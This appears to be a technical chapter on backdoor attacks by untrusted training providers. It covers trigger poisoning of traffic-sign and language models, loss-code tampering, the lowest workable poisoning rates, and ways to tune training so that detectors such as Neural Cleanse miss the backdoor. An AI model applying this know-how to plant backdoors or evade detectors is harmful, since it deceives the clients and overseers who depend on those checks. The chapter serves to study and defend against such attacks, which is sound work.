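A more realistic test used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs and a network that both finds the signs in a picture and sorts them into three classes. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. They were meant to make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The table shows the results in per cent.

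| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The attack also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the backdoored network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

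*BadNets* says in its introduction that clean accuracy fell by less than 1%. This is true for the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points on average. The averages also hide larger drops for speed-limit signs, the target class. With the bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. With the flower, it fell by 3.6 points, although average accuracy rose slightly. There was only one network for each trigger, so chance may explain part of these drops, but the target class lost accuracy in all three networks.

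The traffic-sign client could easily miss such a drop. It has 12,630 test images, an average of about 294 per class. If accuracy on one class fell by 12 points, the model would make about 35 more errors, lowering overall accuracy by only 0.28 points. A model that would otherwise have made 126 errors would make 161, well below the 252 that the client allows. If the client counted errors by class, however, it would find about 38 in the affected class instead of the usual 3.

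A per-class check requires nothing extra, but it is inconclusive. Those 294 photographs show only about ten physical signs, and a single hard-to-read sign could cause up to 30 errors. A careful provider can also run the same check on held-out images and retrain if one class performs poorly.

Later experiments on the 43-class German benchmark found smaller losses in accuracy. In *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024), a clean model and one with a BadNets-style backdoor both scored 98.1% on clean images, and the trigger worked every time. Yang and colleagues tested eight kinds of trigger, poisoning as few images as each attack allowed, and reached average success rates between about 94% and 100%. Their clean models averaged 95.3% accuracy, and their backdoored models averaged between 93.1% and 96.4%, depending on the trigger.

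Differences between honestly trained models are about as large. In *BackdoorBench*, four standard architectures with basic training settings scored between 97.6% and 98.8% on these signs. A client that required 98% would have rejected one of them, and two others would have passed with fewer than 15 errors to spare.

### Choosing the poisoning rate

As the poisoning rate rises, the trigger generally works more often and clean accuracy falls. Gu and colleagues saw both trends on MNIST, where the attack already succeeded when 10% of the training images were poisoned. The loss of clean accuracy can stay small even at twice that rate. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports success rates of 96.7% to 100% for patch triggers at poisoning rates from 5% to 20%, on MNIST and on a similar collection of clothing images. The largest loss of clean accuracy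 was 3.3 points, for a simple linear classifier at the 20% rate.

In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) train models at a series of poisoning rates and plot how often the trigger works at each. The curve stays low at first, rises steeply and then levels off. They define the "resistance point" as the poisoning rate at which the curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten, and approximate it by the rate where success is halfway between its lowest and highest values. Subtle triggers and complicated target behaviour both raise this point.

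The resistance point also depends on training settings such as the learning rate. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov searched for settings that make poisoning harder and raised the resistance point by a factor of three to five, with a small loss of accuracy. These settings help a client that trains its own model on bought data. A client that outsources training can ask for them, but a malicious provider can ignore the request.

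A data supplier has strong reasons to keep the poisoning rate low. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov estimate that the supplier's effort grows roughly in proportion to the share of the data it corrupts, because it has to create accounts, get past moderation and stay within any quota for each contributor. Each additional poisoned image also gives the client another chance to notice something. Neither constraint applies to a training provider. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a malicious model builder could poison even the whole training set. Tests at rates of 5% or lower are therefore weak evidence of how a defence would perform against a provider.

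The provider still has reasons not to poison every image. It has to reach the client's accuracy target, and the network needs enough clean examples to learn when not to give the attacker's answer. Heavy poisoning can also be easier to detect. In *BackdoorBench*, one defence looked for poisoned images by picking 500 whose loss fell unusually fast early in training. When the poisoned images kept their correct labels, all 500 it picked were clean at a poisoning rate of 5%, and all 500 were poisoned at 10%. That defence needs the training data, but several defences that need only the finished model and some clean images also did better at the highest poisoning rates than at moderate ones.

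To look for a good compromise, the provider can train several networks, each with the trigger added to a different share of the training images. It can then test them on held-back images and deliver the one that scores well both with and without the trigger. This requires a few additional training runs.

### Blended, warped and correctly labelled triggers

A patch is easy to see in a photograph, so attackers have developed triggers that are harder to notice. A blended trigger mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) uses a random pattern with a blend ratio of 0.2, so each pixel of the triggered image is 80% original and 20% pattern. WaNet warps the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), WaNet also trains the model on some triggered images that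 keep their true labels. On the traffic-sign benchmark in the 2024 comparison, WaNet worked on 99% of triggered images, and the model classified 98.0% of clean images correctly.

Both methods usually change the labels, so a person who looked through the data could still find a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign. Clean-label attacks avoid this by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. The trigger might be a faint set of stripes or a small checkerboard in each corner.

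These triggers are harder to plant because the network can usually recognise a speed-limit sign without the stripes, so training does little to make it rely on them. The attacker therefore has to poison much of the target class. In the *Decoy Shortcuts* experiments, poisoning 10% of that class gave success rates of 48% for the stripes and under 2% for the corner checkerboards, so the researchers raised the share to 50%. The *Backdoor Cleansing* experiments used 80%. If every class in the traffic-sign data were the same size, 80% of one class would be about 1.9% of the whole training set.

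Keeping the labels correct also makes backdoor attacks harder in text classification. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports an attack that uses writing style as the trigger. On film reviews, it worked almost every time at a poisoning rate of 1% or 2%. On a hate-speech dataset, its success rate rose from zero at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to only about 60% at 10%. Clean accuracy stayed near 90% on all the datasets at every poisoning rate.

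Correct labels can help a data supplier hide images with triggers, but they don't help a training provider do so, because nobody will check the provider's labels. The provider might still want a trigger that is hard to see on the road, or one likely to evade detectors such as Neural Cleanse, which looks for small patterns.

The trigger used in an attack does not have to match the one used in training exactly. On one dataset in *BackdoorBench*, networks that had learned to respond to a patch in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right, but not at the bottom. Higher poisoning rates made networks respond to a wider range of variations. This tolerance helps an attacker whose sticker is slightly crooked, but it also means that a client could find evidence of a backdoor with a pattern that only resembles the real trigger.

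### How few examples can be enough

Estimates of the lowest workable poisoning rate for images vary widely. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) lists the lowest rate at which each of ten attacks exceeds 90% success, including 7% for both the BadNets patch and the blended trigger, and 10% for WaNet. Yang and colleagues planted a small patch in traffic-sign models at a rate of 0.1%, or about 39 images. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed only three of 50,000 images, or 0.006%, to reach the resistance point on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

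Much of this variation comes from the trigger and the training settings, so a single "minimum poisoning rate" is not a useful security threshold. The three-image result used a patch covering 5% of the picture, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose because it is unrealistically easy to learn. They call attacks with such large triggers pointless, since an adversarial patch of similar size can fool a network that has no backdoor.

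Feng and colleagues reduce the share of training images that must be poisoned by designing the trigger instead of picking a convenient pattern. Their trigger shifts an image's internal features into the sparsely populated region between classes, where a few training examples can move the network's decision boundary. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.01% of the training images, or five images, gave attack success rates of at least 94%. They summarise the loss of clean accuracy as below 0.5 points, but in their detailed results the same kinds of network lost between 2.2 and 7.6 points on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A client with a sensible accuracy target might well notice a loss of that size.

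At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, about four of the 39,000 images in the traffic-sign training set would be poisoned. If a data supplier had planted them, a random sample of 1,000 images inspected by the client would have about a 10% chance of including at least one. With 39 poisoned images, the chance would be about 64%. If the training provider had poisoned the images instead, the chance would be zero at any poisoning rate, because the client would be inspecting its own clean copies.

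Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker needs only general facts about the other training examples, such as how many there are and how large they can be. For a linear classifier, the attacker picks a random direction in input space. When the inputs have many dimensions, this direction is almost at right angles to every clean example. The attacker then places the poisoned example along it, at a distance r from the origin. The example's influence on the classifier in that direction grows with r². The n clean examples together can counteract it by at most nτRr, where R is the largest size of a clean example and τ limits how closely any of them lines up with the chosen direction. Since r² grows faster than r, the attacker can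 always make r large enough for the poisoned example to outweigh the clean ones.

The proof allows the poisoned example to be far larger than any real input, and the trigger may have to be large too. Peinemann and colleagues found that much smaller examples worked on real datasets, but they did not study whether a data filter would detect them.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer an explanation of why low poisoning rates work. They analyse a very simple model with two classes and a trigger of strength α added to a share π of the examples in one class. If the model cannot learn new features, the attack's success depends on πα², so an attacker who poisons 100 times fewer examples needs a trigger 10 times as strong. If the model can learn a feature that detects the trigger, success depends on πα⁴, because this feature responds to the square of the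 trigger's strength. For the same reduction in poisoned examples, the attacker then needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In experiments with neural networks on three image datasets, feature learning also let an attacker use weaker triggers.

In the same model, average clean accuracy changes in proportion to π², so poisoning a tenth as many examples has about a hundredth of the effect. The average changes so little because one class gains about as much accuracy as the other loses. This supports checking each class separately. However, real networks are much more complicated than the model, and in *BadNets* it was the target class that lost accuracy.

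For language models, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

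Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what clients outsource. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

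The number of poisoned examples needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that makes the model secretly issue commands to outside software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common at around 1,000 examples.

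Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues measured their backdoors before the usual later stages of training, and one faded when they continued training on clean text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested models after poisoning their initial training data and putting them through the later stages, including reinforcement learning. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Each set-up was run only once, but the results are a reason not to apply the figure of 250 documents to every kind of backdoor.

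An attacker who has also compromised the training software can succeed with even less poisoned data. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates above 97% from a single poisoned image in that situation. A training provider already controls the software, so even if an auditor could show that its dataset was almost entirely clean, the model could still contain a backdoor.

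### Why poisoning cannot keep the trigger rule secret

A yellow square is a simple trigger. A provider might prefer one that depends on a secret key, so that nobody could work out the rule even after seeing many triggered inputs. Digital signatures have this property, since the key holder can easily produce valid signatures but other people cannot learn to do so from examples. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor cannot have this property if the attacker plants it through labels alone.

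Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if input x should activate the backdoor and V(x) = 0 otherwise. Let B(M, x) equal 1 if the backdoor in model M actually fires on x, and 0 if it does not. For inputs drawn from a distribution D, the attacker has installed V with error rates ε₁ and ε₀ if

Pr[B(M, x) = 0 | V(x) = 1] ≤ ε₁ and Pr[B(M, x) = 1 | V(x) = 0] ≤ ε₀.

The first limits how often the backdoor misses a trigger, and the second how often it fires without one.

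A training procedure is "poisoning-based" if V influences it only through a labelled sample S = {(xᵢ, V(xᵢ))}. The label V(xᵢ) indicates whether xᵢ counts as a trigger, and so whether the attacker pairs it with the malicious output. The attacker draws the inputs independently from a distribution D, and may choose D based on V. The architecture, starting parameters, settings and random numbers must not depend on V.

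Kaneko then defines cryptographic asymmetry. Fix an error level ε below one half. The asymmetry exists if both of these conditions hold:

1. The attacker can install V with an efficient poisoning-based procedure, using a reasonable number of samples, with error rates of at most ε and a high chance of success.
2. No efficient defender with a reasonable number of labelled samples has more than a negligible chance of finding a rule V′ that disagrees with V on at most a share ε of inputs.

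"Reasonable" means that the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the security parameter.

The central lemma is that installing V in this way amounts to learning it. Suppose that Train is an efficient poisoning-based procedure that installs V from the sample S. Define h(x) = B(Train(S), x), which means training the model on S and checking whether the backdoor fires on x. Then h is an efficient method of predicting V, and

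Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

Running Train and checking B are efficient, and h depends on V only through the labelled sample, so h is an ordinary learning algorithm. It makes a mistake exactly when the backdoor misses a trigger or fires without one. Weighting those two error rates by how common triggers and non-triggers are gives the bound. If a backdoor misses 5% of triggers, fires on 1% of other inputs, and 10% of inputs are triggers, then h is wrong at most 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4% of the time.

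The impossibility follows because a defender with as many labelled observations as the attacker used can run the attacker's procedure on them. Kaneko assumes that everything about the procedure except V is public. The defender gets a backdoored model whose behaviour predicts V about as well as the attacker's model does. The procedure succeeds as often for the defender as for the attacker, which contradicts the second condition. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because poisoning couldn't install it.

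A secret key does not change this. If the key is part of the input, a defender who can see all the inputs can read it. If the key is in the parameters, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned a model to give a fixed response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled examples to answer whether an input was a trigger. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and a rule with secret weights determined which inputs were triggers. The easy version of the rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512, while the hard version depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. Further tests used three published backdoors for text. The table gives accuracy on new inputs, with triggers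 and non-triggers counting equally, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret combination of 16 numbers | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on the examples they had trained on. They had memorised many of these examples without learning a rule that worked on new inputs. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for full cryptographic security, so this experiment tests the limits of ordinary gradient-based training, not of every possible algorithm.

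Kaneko also measured how many examples each side needed when the trigger was a set of phrases that all had to appear together. For sets of one to ten phrases, the attacker and defender needed the same number or were one step apart on a scale where each step was roughly three times the last.

The result has two important limits for a client. First, the defender must already have labelled observations of triggered inputs. Kaneko notes that white-box access alone does not provide them, and that an attacker can make them harder to find by using a rare trigger. The traffic-sign client has no photographs of yellow squares when the model arrives. It might collect some after an accident, or use trigger reconstruction to propose candidates and test which ones make the model misbehave. Kaneko tried such a reconstruction method in the phrase experiment. With one or two phrases, it worked as well as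 having the true labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

The second limit is that the theorem is about reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It gives the client no test to run on delivery, and a client could detect or remove a backdoor without learning its rule. Rerunning the attacker's procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it means training a model, which the client paid someone else to do. The guarantee fails if the provider lets the secret influence anything besides the labels, such as the random numbers or the finished parameters.

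## Changing the loss during training

A provider that poisons the training data changes the loss indirectly, because each triggered image adds a term to the total loss that training minimizes. A provider that writes the training program can add the same terms directly to the loss and leave the client's dataset unchanged.

### Poisoning as a second loss term

Let L_c be the average loss on clean images, and L_t the average loss on triggered images with the attacker's labels. Suppose each image in a mini-batch carries the trigger with probability q. The batch loss is an average over the images in it, so its expected gradient is

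(1 − q)∇L_c + q∇L_t.

Dividing by 1 − q gives

∇L_c + w∇L_t, where w = q/(1 − q).

This is the gradient of the combined loss L_c + wL_t. The division changes the length of each step but not its direction, so a slightly different learning rate makes up for it. If 5% of the images carry the trigger, w is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. If a provider adds 3,900 triggered copies to the 39,000 traffic-sign images, q is 1/11 and w is 0.1.

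Poisoning the data and adding a separate loss term match only on average. With q at 5% and batches of 100, a batch contains five triggered images on average, but the number usually ranges from about one to nine. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, about nine batches in ten contain none, whereas a separate loss term can have the same weight at every step. The calculation also assumes that the loss on one image does not depend on the rest of the batch. This is not quite true of networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over the whole batch.

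A provider that writes the loss can add a separate term for the trigger, set its weight w to any value, and change w during training, while the network still learns from all 39,000 clean images. To reach w = 1 by poisoning instead, the provider would have to put the trigger on half the images in each batch. The loss can also include terms that no labelled image could produce, such as a penalty on the parameters.

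Auditing the dataset does not reveal this change, because the program creates the triggered images in memory, uses them for one step and discards them. An auditor who inspected the provider's disk would find only the client's own images, correctly labelled. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, which look for poisoned images in the training data, would find none. If the extra loss term uses only labelled examples of the trigger, Kaneko's theorem applies as it does to poisoning, and the provider cannot keep the trigger rule cryptographically secret.

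### Compromised loss code

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) studies this kind of attack by an attacker much weaker than a training provider. The attacker adds malicious code to a library that computes the loss, but never sees the client's data, the training run or the finished model.

They chose the loss code because it is complicated and developers rarely test it properly. Three of the most popular open-source libraries at the time each contained several loss computations for particular tasks, but their tests checked only the dimensions of the resulting array, not its values. Values are hard to test because training on graphics processors gives slightly different numbers on different hardware.

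For each batch, the malicious code computes the normal loss, makes triggered versions of the inputs, gives them the attacker's labels and computes a second loss on them. It then returns

ℓ = α₀ℓ_main + α₁ℓ_backdoor + α₂ℓ_evasion,

where the last term is optional and helps the model pass a particular detector. The code leaves the architecture, the learning rate and the procedure that updates the parameters unchanged.

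The attacker has to choose the weights α. If α₁ is too small, the network does not learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the network does badly at its normal task. The right values depend on the data and the model, which an attacker who supplies only code cannot see. The two tasks also conflict, because the same network has to output "stop" for a plain stop sign and "80 km/h" for an almost identical image with a yellow square. The best balance can shift during training, so a fixed pair of weights may not work throughout.

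Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore let the code recalculate the weights during training, using an existing method called the multiple gradient descent algorithm. With two losses whose gradients are g₀ and g₁, it solves

minimise ‖α₀g₀ + α₁g₁‖², with α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither weight negative.

In other words, it computes the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the main task's gradient is (1, 0) and the backdoor's is (−2, 2). Equal weights give (−0.5, 1). A small step against this gradient lowers the backdoor loss but raises the main loss, because its first entry is negative and the main task's is positive. Weights of 10/13 and 3/13 give the shortest average, (4/13, 6/13). Its dot product with each gradient is 4/13, so a small step against it lowers both losses by the same amount.

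A provider has less need of automatic balancing, because it can train networks with several loss weights and deliver the best one, just as it can with poisoning rates. The method mainly saves it some of those training runs.

### What the attack achieved

The largest test used ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The backdoor made the network label any image with a pattern of nine pixels as "hen". A standard network trained from scratch scored 65.3% on clean images with or without the attack, and the trigger worked 99% of the time. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also fine-tuned a network that already scored 69.1%. Its clean accuracy fell to 68.9% with a single-pixel trigger and to 68.7% with a toy figure as the trigger. Both triggers worked 99% of the time.

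Another experiment put two backdoors in one network whose normal task was to read a two-digit number. One trigger made it output the sum of the digits and the other their product, so for 73 it would output 10 or 21. The table compares the results of automatic balancing and equal fixed weights, in per cent.

| | Reading the number | Multiplying the digits | Adding the digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76 | 0.99 | 9.59 |
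| Equal fixed weights | 94.48 | 94.03 | 93.13 |
| Automatic balancing | 96.04 | 95.47 | 95.17 |

The clean network already gets 9.59% of the sums "right" because numbers such as 07 equal the sum of their digits. Automatic balancing did better on all three tasks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that it improved accuracy on the main task by at least 3%, but their figures show a gain of only 1.56 percentage points over equal weights. A provider that tried several unequal weights might come closer to the accuracy of automatic balancing.

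This network would be difficult for Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small pattern that makes a network classify images of every other class as a single target class. The adding trigger has no single target class, since it makes the network classify 73 as 10 and 52 as 7.

The hidden task can also be more intrusive than the one the client ordered. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network to count the faces in a photograph, with five possible answers from "1" to "5 or more". When one pixel was switched off, the network used the same five outputs to indicate which of four chosen people was in the picture, or that none of them was. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 4% for a network without the backdoor. Its counting accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%. To train the hidden task, the code needs labels for who is in each photograph, which it can take from the image's metadata or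 generate with its own classifier. A 62% success rate is too low for reliable identification, but a client who bought the network to count people in a public building would be running face recognition without knowing it.

In the last experiment, the attack worked on unaltered input. A film-review classifier learned to label reviews positive if they mentioned the director Ed Wood. It did so for 98% of such reviews, and its overall accuracy stayed at 91% because few of the test reviews contained the name.

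### Extra time and memory

Computing the extra loss slows training. For each batch it attacks, the code runs one more forward pass, which puts the inputs through the network, and two more backward passes, which compute gradients. Jia and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. On that estimate, an ordinary step takes as much computation as three forward passes and an attacked step about eight, so attacking every batch would make training take roughly 2.7 times as long. The attack also uses more memory, because the program has to store the intermediate results of each forward pass until it has computed the gradient.

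The attacker can reduce both drawbacks by waiting until training is nearly finished or by attacking only some batches. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the second approach on the film reviews. They altered one batch in ten, replacing half its reviews, so 5% of all the examples carried the trigger. By the estimate above, this would add about 17% to the training time. The model's accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 91.2% across runs, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack.

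A client has to know how long the job should take to recognise an increase of that size. Time and memory depend heavily on the hardware and batch size. Larger batches use more memory but finish sooner. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that the overhead is useful evidence only for models with stable, known baselines across many configurations, and that many popular frameworks lack such baselines.

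The traffic-sign client is even worse off, because the provider owns the machines. The client sees only a delivery date and a bill, and the provider decides both. If a two-hour job took 20 minutes longer, the client would have no reason to notice, and the provider could make up the time with a faster processor. Checking the training time makes more sense for a client that runs somebody else's code on its own machines and has trained similar models before.

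### Certified robustness and trusted graphs

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov discuss two defences. The first is certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input below a stated size will alter the model's answer, so a trigger below that size cannot work. The guarantee does not cover triggers such as a toy in the scene or a name in a review. It also holds for only one way of measuring size, so an attacker may get around it with a change that is small by a different measure. Finally, some small changes ought to alter the answer, such as adding a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1, which makes it a 7.

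A malicious provider can ignore a request to train for this guarantee, as Jia and colleagues note. A client with the parameters can compute some certificates itself, but these would still cover only small changes.

The second defence checks the computational graph, the record of every operation that leads from the inputs to the loss. Computing a backdoor loss takes an extra forward pass, which adds operations to the graph. An expert would build the correct graph once, inspect it and sign it, and the training program would compare its own graph with the signed one. The program would have to do this at every step, because a backdoor can work well even if the code attacks only some of them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype and said they knew of no efficient way to evade it that kept the model accurate.

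The graph check assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code. A training provider also controls the program that compares the graphs, so it can switch that program off or report that the graphs matched. The check would also miss ordinary data poisoning, because triggered images in a dataset pass through the same operations as clean ones.

Since then, some researchers have moved from checking the code to checking its effects. *PoTS* (2025), for instance, describes a protocol that examines individual steps of a language model's training for signs that the trainer is inserting a backdoor.

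People still run a great deal of unchecked code. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, work only if the user runs code that comes with the model. They also cite a survey that found more than 45,000 collections of model files with code that runs automatically, across five platforms, none of which isolates the code from the rest of the user's system. A signed graph would not help against a malicious author of such a model, who could sign a graph that already included the extra operations.

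### How altered training affects detectors

Most detectors that a client can run on a finished model look for traces that a backdoor usually leaves. A provider that controls training can make those traces fainter.

Jia and colleagues used a lower learning rate for the poisoned data than for the clean data. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as giving the backdoor loss a smaller weight. The backdoor becomes weaker, so its target class stands out less from the others. They trained ten models at each of several learning rates on CIFAR-10 and tested them with Neural Cleanse. At one of the lower rates, about half of the backdoored models fell below the detection threshold of 2 and would have passed. With only ten models, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, but even 19% would be a serious weakness, because the provider can evade the test by changing one setting.

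In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that training a backdoor more intensively than usual can also hide it. They first tested three detectors on a standard set of 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored. The detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0% to 17% of the clean ones, giving distinguishing advantages of 0.52 to 0.77.

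They then trained their own backdoored models in three ways. The moderate version used typical settings. The conservative version used less poisoned data and a lower learning rate, and stopped as soon as the trigger worked well enough. The aggressive version used a higher learning rate and trained for much longer. Two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. In the worst case, a detector's success rate on a hate-speech dataset fell from 100% to 0%. In some of the other comparisons, detection could hardly get worse, because one detector already found almost none of the moderate backdoors on film reviews.

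Conservative and aggressive training defeat the detectors for different reasons. Two of the detectors search for a trigger by gradient descent, much as Neural Cleanse does for images. After conservative training, the search can still reach the true trigger, but the loss there remains high. In one case examined by Yan and colleagues, it was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so the detector would probably not identify it as a trigger. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar phrases, so the search has no gradient to follow. The third detector is a classifier trained on statistics of other models' parameters. It failed because aggressive training moved the parameters far outside the range in its training data.

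Conservative training worked best against one of the search methods, and aggressive training worked best against the other two detectors. A client who runs several types of detector is therefore harder to fool than one who runs only one. Yan and colleagues also suggest training detectors on models made with a wider range of settings. Their experiments used one fairly small language model and simple classification tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

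A provider can also add a term to the loss that penalises the internal differences between clean and triggered inputs that many detectors rely on. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested evasion terms against one defence from each of three families. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most 0.9 points, and the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. They concluded that their attack could evade any known defence, but three examples are too few to support that claim. If accuracy on traffic signs also fell by 0.9 points, the client would see about 114 more errors, so a model that would otherwise have made 126 would make 240, just under the limit of 252.

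Detectors have since improved somewhat. In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested their improved version of MM-BD against an attack that trains the classifier together with a second network, which distinguishes triggered images from clean ones by their internal features. The classifier learns to make the two kinds indistinguishable. The original MM-BD detected none of these backdoors, while the improved version detected 40%. The improved version gave false alarms on 4% of clean models for the same dataset, so its distinguishing advantage was at least 0.36.

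In another test, the attacker tampered with a pretrained feature extractor to make triggered images blend in with clean ones. Yang and colleagues then trained traffic-sign classifiers on top of this extractor. The detection rate rose from 4% with the original detector to 60% with the improved one.

These results are encouraging, but both attacks are older than the detector, and their designers had not tried to defeat it. Yang and colleagues did design one attack against their own method, using pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog". The detector still found at least 90% of those backdoors, but that attack changed only the training data. A provider that knew which detector the client used could build the detector's score into the loss, which Yang and colleagues did not test. The client should therefore treat a pass from any published detector as weak evidence, and has some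 reason not to tell the provider which tests it will run.

### Loss terms that store training data

A changed loss can also make a model leak the data it learned from. This matters when the provider can't otherwise take the data, either because training happens in a sealed environment that lets out only the finished model or because the client runs the provider's code on its own machines. It also matters when the provider already has the data, because after delivery anyone who knows how the model stores the data may be able to extract it from the client's product.

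Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, showed two ways to do this with an extra loss term. Both terms look like regularisation, a common and legitimate addition to the loss that discourages large parameters. For the first, the attacker writes the secret as a list of numbers s, such as the brightness of each pixel in some training images, with one number per parameter. The extra term is

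−λ · |correlation between Θ and s|,

where λ sets its strength. Training makes this term small by making the parameters rise and fall with the pixel values. To recover the images, the attacker rescales the parameters to the range from 0 to 255.

The second method stores one bit in the sign of each parameter. If sᵢ is +1 or −1 and the model has n parameters, the extra term is

(λ/n) · Σ max(0, −θᵢsᵢ).

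The loss penalizes only parameters with the wrong sign. The penalty is proportional to the parameter's size and pushes it through zero to the right sign. The attacker then reads the signs as a string of bits. This method is more accurate than the first but stores only an eighth as many images, because each parameter holds one bit and each pixel takes eight.

The table shows results for the stronger setting of each method. The pixel error is the average difference between the original and the recovered image, on a scale from 0 to 255.

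| Model's task | Method | Greyscale images stored | Change in accuracy (points) | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object | Correlation | 455 | −1.80 | 29.9 |
| Ten kinds of object | Signs | 56 | −0.58 | 3.5 |
| Gender from a face | Correlation | 200 | −0.16 | 15.0 |
| Gender from a face | Signs | 25 | +0.01 | 0.2 |
| Identity from a face | Correlation | 200 | −1.44 | 38.6 |
| Identity from a face | Signs | 25 | −2.63 | 7.5 |

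The traffic-sign network has 1.5 million parameters, and a 48-by-48 greyscale image has 2,304 pixels. By the same arithmetic, the network could hold about 650 of the 39,000 training images with the correlation method, or about 80 with the sign method. A 0.58-point drop in accuracy would mean about 73 more errors on the client's test set and would probably pass, but a 1.8-point drop would mean about 227 more errors and would not pass.

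A client with white-box access can examine the distribution of the parameters. Song and colleagues examined an ordinary network layer whose parameters formed a bell curve around zero. The correlation method produced a visibly different shape. The sign method bunched the parameters closer to zero, which one standard form of regularisation also does. As with training time, the client needs to know what is normal for its model before it can call a distribution abnormal. Reading the training code may not be conclusive either, because the malicious terms look much like standard ones.

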